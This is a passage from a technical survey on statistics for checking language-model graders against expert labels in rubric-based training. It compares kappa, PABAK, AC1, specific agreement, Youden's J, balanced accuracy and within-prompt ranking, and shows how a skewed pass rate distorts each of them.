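Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap between percent agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues describe its labels as evenly divided between "A", "B" and "tie", so that chance agreement is about one third, and say that 85 percent agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. At that chance rate, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to only 65 percent agreement. The two figures probably cover different items. Their exact-agreement figure leaves out every pair that humans called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include those pairs, and a model that rarely declares a tie will get most of them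 wrong.

RewardBench is easier to interpret because the researchers randomized the order of the responses, so "A" and "B" should each be right about half the time, and chance agreement should be close to 50 percent. Kappa is then roughly twice the agreement minus 1, and the deflation roughly equals the model's error rate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, agreed with the labels 94.4 percent of the time and had a deflation of 5.8 points. These results are a good reason not to read 85 percent agreement as near-perfect, but they have little bearing on the dispute over prevalence, which concerns labels that are far from evenly divided.

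### PABAK sets chance agreement at one half

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed a way to separate the influences on kappa in *Bias, prevalence and kappa* (1993). They defined two indices. With a grader and an expert as the raters, these are

$$\mathrm{PI} = \text{share both pass} - \text{share both fail}$$

$$\mathrm{BI} = \text{share of false passes} - \text{share of false fails}$$

The prevalence index, PI, is 0 when the raters agree on as many passes as fails. The bias index, BI, is the grader's pass rate minus the expert's. Both shares in BI are shares of all verdicts, unlike the false-pass and false-fail rates used elsewhere. Kappa follows from the two indices and raw agreement:

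$$\kappa = \frac{(2 \times \text{agreement} - 1) - \mathrm{PI}^2 + \mathrm{BI}^2}{1 - \mathrm{PI}^2 + \mathrm{BI}^2}$$

A large prevalence index lowers kappa, as in the first paradox, while a large bias index raises it, as in the second. If both indices are 0, kappa reduces to

$$\mathrm{PABAK} = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$$

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is kappa computed after replacing the two agreement cells with their average and the two disagreement cells with theirs. Each rater in the adjusted table passes exactly half the cases, so chance agreement is 50 percent.

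At a 95 percent pass rate, the running grader has a PI of 0.86, a BI of −0.04, a kappa of 0.55 and a PABAK of 0.885. The PI and BI show that skew, rather than a difference between the raters' pass rates, accounts for nearly all of the gap between kappa and PABAK. Byrt and colleagues recommended reporting measures of bias and prevalence alongside kappa for this reason. PABAK alone only rescales raw agreement, so 90 percent agreement always becomes 0.80, whether or not the grader can recognize a fail.

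### AC1 treats chance as occasional guessing

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, challenged how kappa defines chance agreement. If two doctors examine 100 people and agree that 95 are healthy, most of that agreement probably isn't luck, because healthy people are often easy to recognize. But kappa calculates chance agreement as if both doctors had assigned all their verdicts at random.

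Gwet instead assumed that raters are certain about some cases and guess on others, and that a guess is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. Raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and they then agree half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the probability that at least one rater guesses.

Nobody can observe that probability directly, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the verdicts are divided. If $m$ is the average of the two raters' pass rates, the estimate is $4m(1-m)$. This equals 1 when half the verdicts are passes and 0 when all of them are. Halving it gives the chance term:

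$$p_e = 2m(1-m), \qquad \mathrm{AC1} = \frac{\text{agreement} - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

At a 95 percent pass rate, the running grader and the expert have an average pass rate of 93.1 percent. Chance agreement is then 12.8 percent by Gwet's definition, compared with 87.1 percent by Cohen's, and AC1 is 0.934.

The weak step in AC1 is its estimate of guessing, which assumes that raters who pass nearly everything are nearly always certain. That might be reasonable for doctors looking at healthy people, but a lenient grader may pass whatever it can't judge, and AC1 treats those passes as a sign of certainty. Gupta and Joshi found that language-model graders tend to err towards accepting.

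### Comparing the coefficients on a useless grader

The table below applies the three coefficients to the running grader and to a grader that passes everything.

| Coefficient and grader | π = 50% | π = 80% | π = 95% | π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, running grader | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Kappa, always passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PABAK, running grader | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
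| PABAK, always passes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| AC1, running grader | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.934 | 0.945 |
| AC1, always passes | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.947 | 0.990 |

At a 95 percent pass rate, a useless grader that passes everything scores higher on both PABAK and AC1 than a grader that catches 80 percent of true fails. This starts at a pass rate of about 94 percent for PABAK, as it does for raw agreement. For AC1 it starts at about 93 percent, because every additional pass verdict raises the average pass rate and so lowers the chance term. Even when half the responses truly fail, and the always-pass grader is no more accurate than a coin flip, its AC1 is 0.20.

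The replacements also vary with the pass rate. As it rises from 50 to 99 percent, the running grader's PABAK rises by 0.15 and its AC1 by 0.19. These changes are smaller than kappa's fall of 0.53, but a developer could still mistake them for an improvement in the grader. For the strict grader, with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, PABAK falls from 0.75 to 0.60. That grader's AC1 stays between about 0.72 and 0.75 at the pass rates in the table, but AC1 is not constant in general.

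The choice between kappa and a coefficient less sensitive to prevalence depends on whether knowing the pass rate should count as skill. In an example from Jarmak, two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Their kappa is 0.44, their PABAK is 0.80 and their AC1 is 0.88. If each had instead passed a random 90 percent without reading anything, they would agree on 82 items and their kappa would be 0, but their PABAK would still be 0.64 and their AC1 0.78. Gwet could reply that these raters aren't guessing in the sense used by the model behind AC1, where a guesser would pass only half the items.

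Kappa's definition of chance agreement is better for graders that supply rewards. A grader that reproduces the overall pass rate without reading the responses gives them either identical or random rewards, so the policy learns nothing useful from it, however often it agrees with the expert. A kappa clearly above 0 rules out such a grader, whereas a high PABAK or AC1 does not. However, the developer can't tell from a low kappa whether the grader is poor or the fails are rare.

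Kappa also fails when a criterion becomes so easy that the grader and the expert both pass every response in a sample. Agreement and chance agreement are then both 100 percent, and the formula divides zero by zero. Jarmak stresses that kappa is undefined in this case, not perfect. A policy that has mastered a criterion will often produce such samples, so anyone averaging kappa over criteria has to decide how to handle them. PABAK and AC1 both equal 1 here, even though a sample without fails can't show whether the grader would catch one.

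### How rubric studies have handled the problem

On the easiest chemistry question, Rao and Callison-Burch found kappas near 0 on criteria that students met more than 89 percent of the time. They point out that a grader could reach 93 percent accuracy on one of these by passing everyone. Their grader apparently did this on the criterion where it matched the human on 27 of 29 answers and had a kappa of exactly 0, passing even the two answers that the human failed.

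PABAK is 0.86 both for this criterion, where the grader passed everyone, and for the one with equal accuracy but a kappa of 0.47, where the grader and the human agreed on one fail. AC1 is slightly higher for the first criterion (0.926) than for the second (0.921), even though the grader caught no fails on the first.

The confidence intervals also need careful reading. For the criterion with a shared fail, the 95 percent interval for kappa runs from 0 to 1. For the one where the grader passed everyone, both ends are 0. The second interval has no width because Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the answers, and a grader with only pass verdicts has a kappa of 0 in every resample where kappa is defined. It isn't evidence of precision, since two fails are too few to show how well the grader would recognize others. Prevalence doesn't explain every low kappa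 on this question. On a criterion about whole numbers and indivisible units, kappa was 0.03, but accuracy was also low at 58.6 percent, so PABAK would be only 0.17.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had three frontier models check research plans against general guidelines. Pairs of models agreed on about 90 to 95 percent of items for the guideline "no ethical issues", but kappa was only 0.18 to 0.25. They agreed less often on whether a plan handled all the criteria (80 to 84 percent of items), but kappa was higher, at 0.57 to 0.63. The researchers say kappa was low on ethics mainly because a large majority of the plans were ethically sound.

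That explanation is plausible, but the low kappas also reflect real disagreement. One pair of models had 94.6 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.20. If both raised ethical objections equally often, each did so on about 3.5 percent of items, and when one objected, the other also objected only 23 percent of the time. AC1 for the same pair would be about 0.94, which would hide how rarely their objections coincided.

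This can happen even if the models are decent graders. If 96.5 percent of items truly passed, two independent runs of the running grader would have a kappa of only 0.27, because most of its fail verdicts would be mistakes. Without expert labels, nobody can tell whether the models are missing ethical problems or raising false alarms.

Some researchers report kappa and AC1 together. Because its labels were highly skewed, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for 908 comments on scientific papers that two scientists had each assessed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 records of AI agents at work, and the researchers decided before the study began to report AC1 beside kappa. On one question, agreement was 65 percent at first. After the annotators met to revise the guideline and labelled every record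 again, agreement was 74.2 percent, AC1 0.595 and kappa 0.306.

Much of the study's low kappa (0.306, compared with an AC1 of 0.595) comes from disagreement between the annotators. The study presents the gap between the coefficients as an example of the prevalence paradox, since both annotators answered "yes" at least 69 percent of the time. Together, these three figures imply that both annotators said "yes" to 76 records, both said "no" to 13, and they disagreed on 31. They agreed on fewer than a third of the 44 records that at least one of them marked "no". PABAK, which removes the effect of the skew entirely, would still be only 0.48. A reader who treats AC1 as the corrected figure could miss this disagreement.

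*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) deliberately omits kappa, on the grounds that it collapses when labels are skewed. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of answers differed only in presentation, such as added citations. They agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, with a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918, and both called 183 pairs equivalent. Kappa would be roughly 0.1 if every disagreement was over whether a pair was equivalent.

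Their choice is reasonable for that purpose. They needed pairs that people consider equivalent, and 183 joint verdicts are direct evidence that they had them. But the annotators agreed on a verdict other than "equivalent" only once, so the same data can't show that they would recognize a real difference. A developer validating a grader late in training, when most responses pass, instead needs to know whether the grader detects the few that don't.

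Hoehler doubted that any adjustment could make up for a sample with too few cases of one kind. In simulations, a kappa adjusted for bias and prevalence substantially overestimated reliability when those effects were present. Hoehler advised looking for samples in which about half the cases are positive. With such a sample, the grader in the running example has a kappa, a PABAK and an AC1 of 0.75, so it hardly matters which one the developer reports. But it is hard to find enough fails to fill half the sample when only one in every twenty or hundred of the policy's responses is a fail.

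## The case for reporting error rates separately for passes and fails

Kappa, PABAK and AC1 each reduce the two-by-two table to one number, so none of them shows which kind of mistake a grader makes. When half the responses truly pass, the running grader and the strict grader both have a kappa of 0.75, though one passes a fifth of the bad responses and the other fails a fifth of the good ones. Some statisticians and AI researchers therefore want separate figures for passes and fails.

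### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed such a pair in 1990, in a companion to the paper that described kappa's paradoxes. If two raters both pass $a$ cases, both fail $d$ and disagree on $b + c$, then

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Positive agreement is the share of all pass verdicts, from either rater, that the other rater matched. Negative agreement is the same share for fail verdicts. Of the two tables behind the first paradox, the balanced one has a positive agreement of 0.84 and a negative agreement of 0.86, while the skewed one has 0.91 and 0.40. Kappa is also lower for the skewed table, but only the separate figures show that the low agreement is on fails.

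de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, revived the idea for doctors. They argue that kappa answers a question about a whole sample of patients (how well do the raters tell them apart?), whereas a doctor wants to know whether a colleague would give this patient the same diagnosis. Specific agreement, their name for the pair, answers the doctor's question directly.

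Hospital data show that a high overall agreement score can accompany poor agreement on positive cases. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (2009) compared the two sources for 32 medical conditions, most of them rare. PABAK was at least 0.72 for every condition and negative agreement at least 0.92, but positive agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. For some conditions, the sources seldom agreed on which patients had the disease, even though they almost always agreed on which patients didn't.

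Positive and negative agreement still depend on prevalence, however. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that positive agreement is the same as the F1 score. Negative agreement is the F1 score for the fail class, so negative agreement for the grader in our running example falls from 0.86 to 0.24 as the pass rate rises from 50 to 99 percent.

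De Vet and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on prevalence and defend it. They constructed two tables, in both of which rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 pairs of X-rays. When about 80 percent of the verdicts are "progression", agreement is 0.89 on progression and 0.56 on its absence. When 37 percent are, the figures are 0.77 and 0.86. They say that prevalence has a direct clinical meaning in these figures, because each one is the probability that a second doctor would confirm a particular verdict. That is a fair defence for someone deciding how far to trust one fail verdict, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the grader has changed since the last checkpoint.

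Error rates are comparable across pass rates only if their denominators come from the expert's verdicts alone. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls positive and negative agreement "analogous to sensitivity and specificity", but the analogy is loose. Negative agreement combines the share of true fails that the grader catches with the share of its fail verdicts that are right, and the second share drops as true fails become rarer, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. The true negative rate (TNR) is the first share alone, so the pass rate doesn't enter its calculation. The same holds for the true positive rate (TPR), the share of true passes that the grader passes. Both rates could still change if the policy's new responses are harder or easier to grade.

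### Rates and shares of all verdicts

The error figures that Mahmoud and colleagues label "FP" and "FN" are shares of all verdicts, not rates within one class:

$$\text{false-pass share} = (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{TNR}), \qquad \text{false-fail share} = \pi(1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

Both shares change with the pass rate π even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Dividing them by 1 − π and π respectively would recover those rates, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report π for the responses in this comparison. The nearest figure is the reward their reference panel gave the untrained policy on another set of prompts, 0.246 in medicine and 0.302 in science. All their criteria have positive weights, so this reward is a weighted share of passes.

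The table uses a medical pass rate of 24.6 percent. The last column keeps each grader's estimated error rates but raises the pass rate to 80 percent.

| Grader, medical prompts | Agreement | False passes, share | False fails, share | False-pass rate, estimated | False-fail rate, estimated | J, estimated | Agreement if 80% passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6% | 13% | 0.81 | 88% |
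| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 14% | 28% | 0.59 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 49% | 4% | 0.47 | 87% |

GPT-4o-mini is strict by the estimated rates, failing 28 percent of good content and passing 14 percent of bad. It looks lenient by the shares because it makes more false passes than false fails, but this is only because the untrained policy produces about three times as much bad content as good. In science, the same calculation gives a false-pass rate of 28 percent and a false-fail rate of 15 percent, so the model is lenient there.

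These estimates are rough. The reward counts a criterion as met only if all three panel members agree, while the error figures use a majority vote, so the true pass rate was probably higher. But GPT-4o-mini's medical false-fail rate exceeds its false-pass rate at any pass rate below 40 percent, and another analysis in the paper, which gives partial credit when the panel is split, puts the untrained policy at 29 percent.

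The last column matters more for training. On the untrained policy's responses, Qwen3-30B-A3B agrees with the panel 21 points less often than GPT-4o-mini does. At an 80 percent pass rate, it would agree 12 points more often than GPT-4o-mini, although neither grader had changed and Qwen3-30B-A3B would still pass about half of the bad content. A developer who compared the graders by agreement late in training would pick the one with the lower J.

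### Choosing a grader by Youden's J

Two error rates don't always show which grader is better, because one grader may catch more bad responses while another wrongly fails fewer good ones. Collot and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, therefore look for a single number with three properties. It shouldn't depend on how common each class is, it should stay the same if the labels "positive" and "negative" are swapped, and it should count performance on both classes. F1 has none of these properties, since it leaves out correct verdicts on the negative class. Kappa lacks the first, and Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is pointless when the true labels are known.

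Their argument for J starts from the fact that graders are often used to compare how frequently different models do something. A grader's own pass rate, $q$, equals FPR + $J$π, where FPR is the false-pass rate, so the grader multiplies a true difference between two models by J. For example, if the policy improves from 80 to 90 percent between two checkpoints, the grader in the running example measures an improvement from 80 to 87.5 percent. With a J of 0.40, it would measure an improvement of only four points. A grader that passes everything would measure no improvement, so J rules out useless graders, as kappa does, but doesn't fall when fails become rare.

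Collot and colleagues recommend publishing balanced accuracy, which ranks graders in the same order and has a more familiar scale. They give two cases from their own work in which pairs of graders, which they call judges, checked for rare faults such as safety violations. A violation corresponds to a fail here. The last row gives phi, calculated from their counts.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
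|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fails caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Good responses wrongly failed | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 | 20 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

In the first case, only 8.3 percent of responses are violations. Judge B makes 48 fewer mistakes in total, so its accuracy is higher, but it misses 36 of the 83 violations, while judge A misses 20. Collot and colleagues conclude that balanced accuracy correctly ranks judge A higher in both cases.

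That conclusion leaves out sampling noise. With enough responses, any grader with a positive J and fixed error rates will put two models in the right order, however much it shrinks the difference. With a limited sample, the order depends on how large the measured difference is relative to the noise in the measured rates, which is proportional to

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This ratio ranks graders applied to the same models exactly as phi does. If the models commit violations about as often as the test responses did, the two judges in the first case order the models almost equally well. In the second case, judge B is better because it never raises a false alarm. Judge A would need about a third more responses to order two similar models as reliably.

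J is still safer than phi when the pass rate is going to change, because phi from an early checkpoint may not apply to a later one. A developer who has kept TPR and TNR doesn't need to choose between J and phi, since the two rates and the current pass rate are enough to calculate either one, or any other metric based on the two-by-two table. The two rates can't be calculated from J alone.

### The simulation of 100,000 comparisons

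Collot and colleagues tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had five models, with true violation rates between 1 and 50 percent, and three graders, with TPR and FPR drawn at random between 0 and 1. Every grader judged a sample of responses from each model, and the best grader was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then calculated four metrics for each grader on a separate labelled set and checked how often the grader that scored highest on each metric was the best one.

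| Metric used to choose the grader | Chose the best grader | Average loss in ordering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The metrics differed more as violations became rarer in the labelled set. When violations made up 0.5 to 5 percent of the set, accuracy had the highest loss of the four metrics, more than double its loss on balanced sets, while balanced accuracy's loss rose only slightly. Adding labels helped every metric up to about 1,000 or 2,000 labels, but made little difference after that.

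Balanced accuracy clearly beats accuracy here, but the simulated graders are unlike the ones a developer would choose between. Their TPR and FPR are drawn independently from the whole range, so half of them do worse than chance. Serious candidates are usually much closer together, so the balance between the two error rates can matter as much as a small difference in J. The simulation didn't include phi or kappa, so it can't show whether either would have done better. It also gives each grader the same error rates on every model, which Collot and colleagues name as a limitation because graders may favour responses from related models.

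### Balanced accuracy on single criteria

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used balanced accuracy to test graders on individual criteria. Its benchmark contains 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a real model response and one criterion. Four language models first marked complete rubrics, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then marked the disputed criteria one at a time. The 2,034 criteria on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models read the four explanations and gave their own verdicts, and the 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set. In a sample of 160 items, 85 percent of the labels matched human verdicts.

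| Grader | Balanced accuracy, easy | Balanced accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o's results correspond to a J of 0.69 on the easy set and 0.12 on the hard set. If two policies' true pass rates differed by ten points on criteria like those in the hard set, GPT-4o's grades would show a difference of about one point. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 percent.

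The scores are affected by how Pan and colleagues built the hard set, which contains only criteria that the four marking models disagreed on, so at least one of them was wrong on every item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, which helps explain its low score, while o3 was one of the two models that supplied the labels. The benchmark also leaves out criteria that were easy for all four models at the outset, so a grader's balanced accuracy would probably be higher on a complete rubric than on either set.

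On a mixture of easy and hard items, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy rose from 63.4 percent when it marked the whole rubric at once without giving reasons to 82.2 percent when it marked each criterion separately and gave reasons first. The gain may not carry over to every rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared separate marking with whole-rubric marking on medical responses, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

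Pan and colleagues don't report TPR and TNR, so their main results can't show whether a weak grader is too lenient or too strict. Another of their experiments suggests how much this can matter. Three graders marked the same model's responses on a different benchmark. When they marked the whole rubric at once without explanations, GPT-4o judged 80 percent of the criteria to be met and GPT-5.1 judged 55 percent. When they marked each criterion separately and gave reasons, the range across the three graders narrowed to between 62 and 74 percent. Balanced accuracy alone can't reveal such differences in leniency, because a lenient grader and a strict one get the same score if their two error rates are swapped.

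### When one error costs more than the other

An obvious objection to J is that it counts both error rates equally, although a false pass on a dangerous dose may be far worse than a false fail on a harmless omission. Collot and colleagues concede that a safety team might care mostly about catching violations, and they advise inspecting the rates for each class as well. A weighted version of J makes the preference explicit:

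$$J_w = 2\left[w\,\mathrm{TNR} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{TPR}\right] - 1$$

The weight $w$ sets how much performance on true fails counts. At $w$ = 0.5 the weighted score is ordinary J, and the running grader and the strict grader tie at 0.75. At $w$ = 0.8 the running grader scores 0.66 and the strict grader 0.84.

It is often more natural to put a price on single mistakes than on rates. Suppose one false pass does as much harm as $k$ false fails. The average harm per verdict is then

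$$k(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{TNR}) + \pi(1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

and the weight that ranks graders by this harm is

$$w = \frac{k(1-\pi)}{k(1-\pi)+\pi}$$

Ordinary J is correct only if $k$ = π/(1 − π). At a 50 percent pass rate, this means that a false pass and a false fail do equal harm, but at 95 percent one false pass is as bad as 19 false fails, and at 99 percent it is as bad as 99. So J gives the two classes equal weight by treating each mistake on the rarer class as more serious. If every mistake does the same harm, so that $k$ = 1, $J_w$ becomes PABAK, which means it depends on the pass rate again and rewards a grader that passes everything.

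A metric that gives each type of mistake a fixed weight must therefore depend on the pass rate. With $k$ = 5, when half the responses truly pass, the strict grader does less than half as much harm as the running grader, because true fails are common and it catches more of them. Above a pass rate of about 83 percent, the running grader does less harm. At 95 percent, it does about half as much harm as the strict grader, whose mistakes are mostly false fails. So as the pass rate rises during training, the better grader changes even though both graders mark as before. The right $k$ depends on how each type of error affects the policy's updates, and it may differ between criteria.

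A developer who can't name a value for $k$, or who expects the pass rate to move past the point where the preferred grader changes, should report the two rates separately. J is adequate for a quick choice between graders when one is better on both rates, but in that case the two rates lead to the same choice. Reporting both rates also makes it easier to state how many true fails were used to compute TNR, a number that may be very small late in training.

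The rates also have to stay apart when a developer wants the policy's actual pass rate and not just the change between checkpoints. Rearranging the formula for the grader's own pass rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

If 95 percent of responses truly pass, the running grader passes 91 percent of all responses and the strict grader passes 76 percent. Both have the same J, but the correction subtracts 0.20 from the running grader's pass rate and 0.05 from the strict grader's. J also doesn't change when a grader becomes more lenient if its TPR rises as much as its TNR falls. If the running grader's TPR rose from 0.95 to 0.99 while its TNR fell from 0.80 to 0.76, J would stay at 0.75, but the grader would pass 24 percent of bad responses instead of 20 percent.

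## The case for judging a grader by how it ranks responses

Youden's J compares the grader's verdicts with the expert's one at a time, but a GRPO update depends on how each response's reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. Some researchers therefore want to test graders on those comparisons, using pairwise accuracy or the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores within each prompt.

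### Errors that cancel within a group

In the fever example, none of the four responses recommends aspirin. Suppose the grader misreads that criterion and fails all four. Each response's reward falls by 0.31, and so does the average, so the advantages and the update are the same as with correct verdicts. Yet agreement is only 75 percent, because four of the sixteen verdicts are wrong. With the single false pass considered earlier, agreement was 94 percent, but the update encouraged a response that lacked advice on urgent care.

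Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive the general rule for a simplified policy. If the policy produces response $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the response's own contribution to its change during training is proportional to

$$p(y)\,[\,r(y) - \bar r\,]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Adding a constant to every reward raises $r(y)$ and $\bar r$ equally and has no effect.

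If leniency always worked like such a constant, developers could ignore the large differences in leniency between graders. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 designs with accuracies between 92.7 and 98.3 percent. The leniency rate was 81.3 percent with a basic prompt and 52.4 percent with a long, detailed one.

But an error cancels only if it is the same for every response in the group. On a pass/fail criterion, that means all the responses must deserve the same verdict and all receive the opposite one. If one of the four responses had recommended aspirin, failing them all would have removed the penalty it deserved relative to the others. The running grader's leniency doesn't cancel either, because it passes a random fifth of the bad responses and fails the rest. A good response still earns 0.75 (J) more than a bad one on average, but within a group some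 bad responses get the same reward as good ones.

### High pooled agreement with no discrimination

The strongest argument for comparing responses within a prompt is that a grader can score well on pooled verdicts without distinguishing any two responses. Suppose 1,000 responses are each graded on two criteria, an easy one that 95 percent pass and a hard one that 5 percent pass. A grader that passes every response on the first and fails every response on the second gets 95 percent of the verdicts right but gives all the responses the same score.

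| | Easy criterion | Hard criterion | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True passes | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| True fails | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| TNR | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

This grader gives every response the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. It still beats the running grader on pooled agreement, kappa and J. Its verdicts carry information only about which criterion is harder.

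J equals the covariance between verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the labels, and the covariance has two parts:

$$\text{pooled covariance} = \text{average covariance within criteria} + \text{covariance between criteria}$$

The part between criteria measures whether the grader passes more responses on the criteria that more responses truly pass. Here it is 0.225, and the part within criteria is 0. Dividing 0.225 by the labels' variance of 0.25 gives the J of 0.90. Only the part within criteria can help distinguish the policy's responses from one another.

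Pooled J can therefore change with the policy, even though its formula contains no pass rate. If the policy passed each criterion 50 percent of the time, this grader's pooled J would be 0. If the policy then improved to 95 percent on the first criterion and stayed at 50 percent on the second, J would rise to 0.56, even though the grader would still be useless. J stays constant only if TPR and TNR are the same on every criterion or the mix of criteria within each class doesn't change.

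Switching from agreement to kappa doesn't solve this. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for designing prompts and rubrics together, uses kappa because one type of rubric consists almost entirely of fails, which inflates raw agreement. Kappa corrects for that when it is calculated separately for each type, but when types are mixed, a grader can still raise its kappa by predicting fails for the type that usually fails.

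One remedy is to calculate J for each criterion. If every prompt has its own rubric, this requires labels for several responses to the same prompt, because each criterion applies only to that prompt's responses. A sample with one response from each of 1,000 prompts can't measure how well a grader distinguishes between responses to the same prompt, so experts would have to label several responses to each of fewer prompts.

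### Pooled and within-prompt results in practice

The gap between the two kinds of measurement is large in real data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on best-of-n selection, which means choosing the best of several responses without training the policy. The test used 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response the judge scored highest captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

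Much of the pooled correlation came from some prompts getting better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. The judge's scores were also so coarse that 67 percent of pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21 to 61 percent. Landesberg recommends reporting the within-prompt signal, the tie rate and the quality of the selected responses instead of global agreement.

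Pooling datasets can have a similar effect. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that language-model judges had excellent reliability on pooled data, and attributes this largely to benchmarks where quality is easy to judge. On open-ended benchmarks, the judges' reliability dropped significantly, while the human panels remained consistent.

Pooling can hide or reverse the direction of a relationship, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Mahmoud and colleagues found a case when they examined whether responses that met more criteria also made more incorrect factual claims. Across all prompts and checkpoints, the correlation appeared to be zero or negative. Responses to hard prompts met fewer criteria and contained more errors, which masked what happened on any given prompt as training progressed.

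Subtracting each prompt's average across checkpoints from both measures removed the differences between prompts and left a correlation of +0.18 over 200 prompts and eight checkpoints. As the policy met more of a prompt's criteria, it also made more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.03), so the increase came mainly from longer answers with more claims.

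This analysis compares rubric scores with factual errors, not a grader with an expert, so it doesn't measure how much pooling distorts agreement. But GRPO likewise subtracts each group's average reward, so a pooled correlation includes differences between prompts that GRPO discards. Those can outweigh the differences between responses to the same prompt, which GRPO keeps.

### Ties when most responses pass

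Within-prompt comparisons have a serious weakness late in training, because few pairs of responses still differ. If every response has the same chance π of passing a criterion, the share of pairs that truly differ on it is 2π(1 − π). The table gives this share and several other quantities for such a criterion.

| | π = 50% | π = 80% | π = 95% | π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that truly differ | 50% | 32% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
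| Groups of 16 with no true difference | under 0.1% | 3% | 44% | 85% |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for matching ties, running grader | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Same, grader that passes everything | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.905 | 0.98 |
| Share of the running grader's distinctions that are right | 78% | 76% | 45% | 14% |

In practice the pass rate varies between prompts, which leaves fewer useful pairs. If the policy always passes on 95 percent of prompts and always fails on the rest, the overall pass rate is 95 percent, but all responses to the same prompt have the same outcome. In general, variation between prompts lowers the share of pairs with different outcomes by twice the variance of the prompts' pass rates.

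Crediting the grader for matching ties, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend, brings back the problem with raw agreement. At a 95 percent pass rate, a grader that passes everything scores higher than the running grader. The same effect appears in their translation data, where most of what looks like skill on this scale comes from the frequency of ties. A hypothetical scorer that ties every pair has an accuracy of 0.534, compared with 0.605 for the best real scorer.

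Ignoring the expert's ties avoids that, and the running grader then scores the same at every pass rate. But those pairs still affect the policy's training. When two responses are equally good and the grader passes only one, the update favours that one for no reason. At a 50 percent pass rate, 78 percent of the running grader's distinctions between responses are right. At a 95 percent pass rate, only 45 percent are right, and nearly all the rest are between two good responses. A developer who calculates accuracy only on pairs whose responses differ in quality would miss this change.

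One benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), does penalize such unwarranted preferences. It includes 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model, which gives responses numerical scores, does well on these prompts if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

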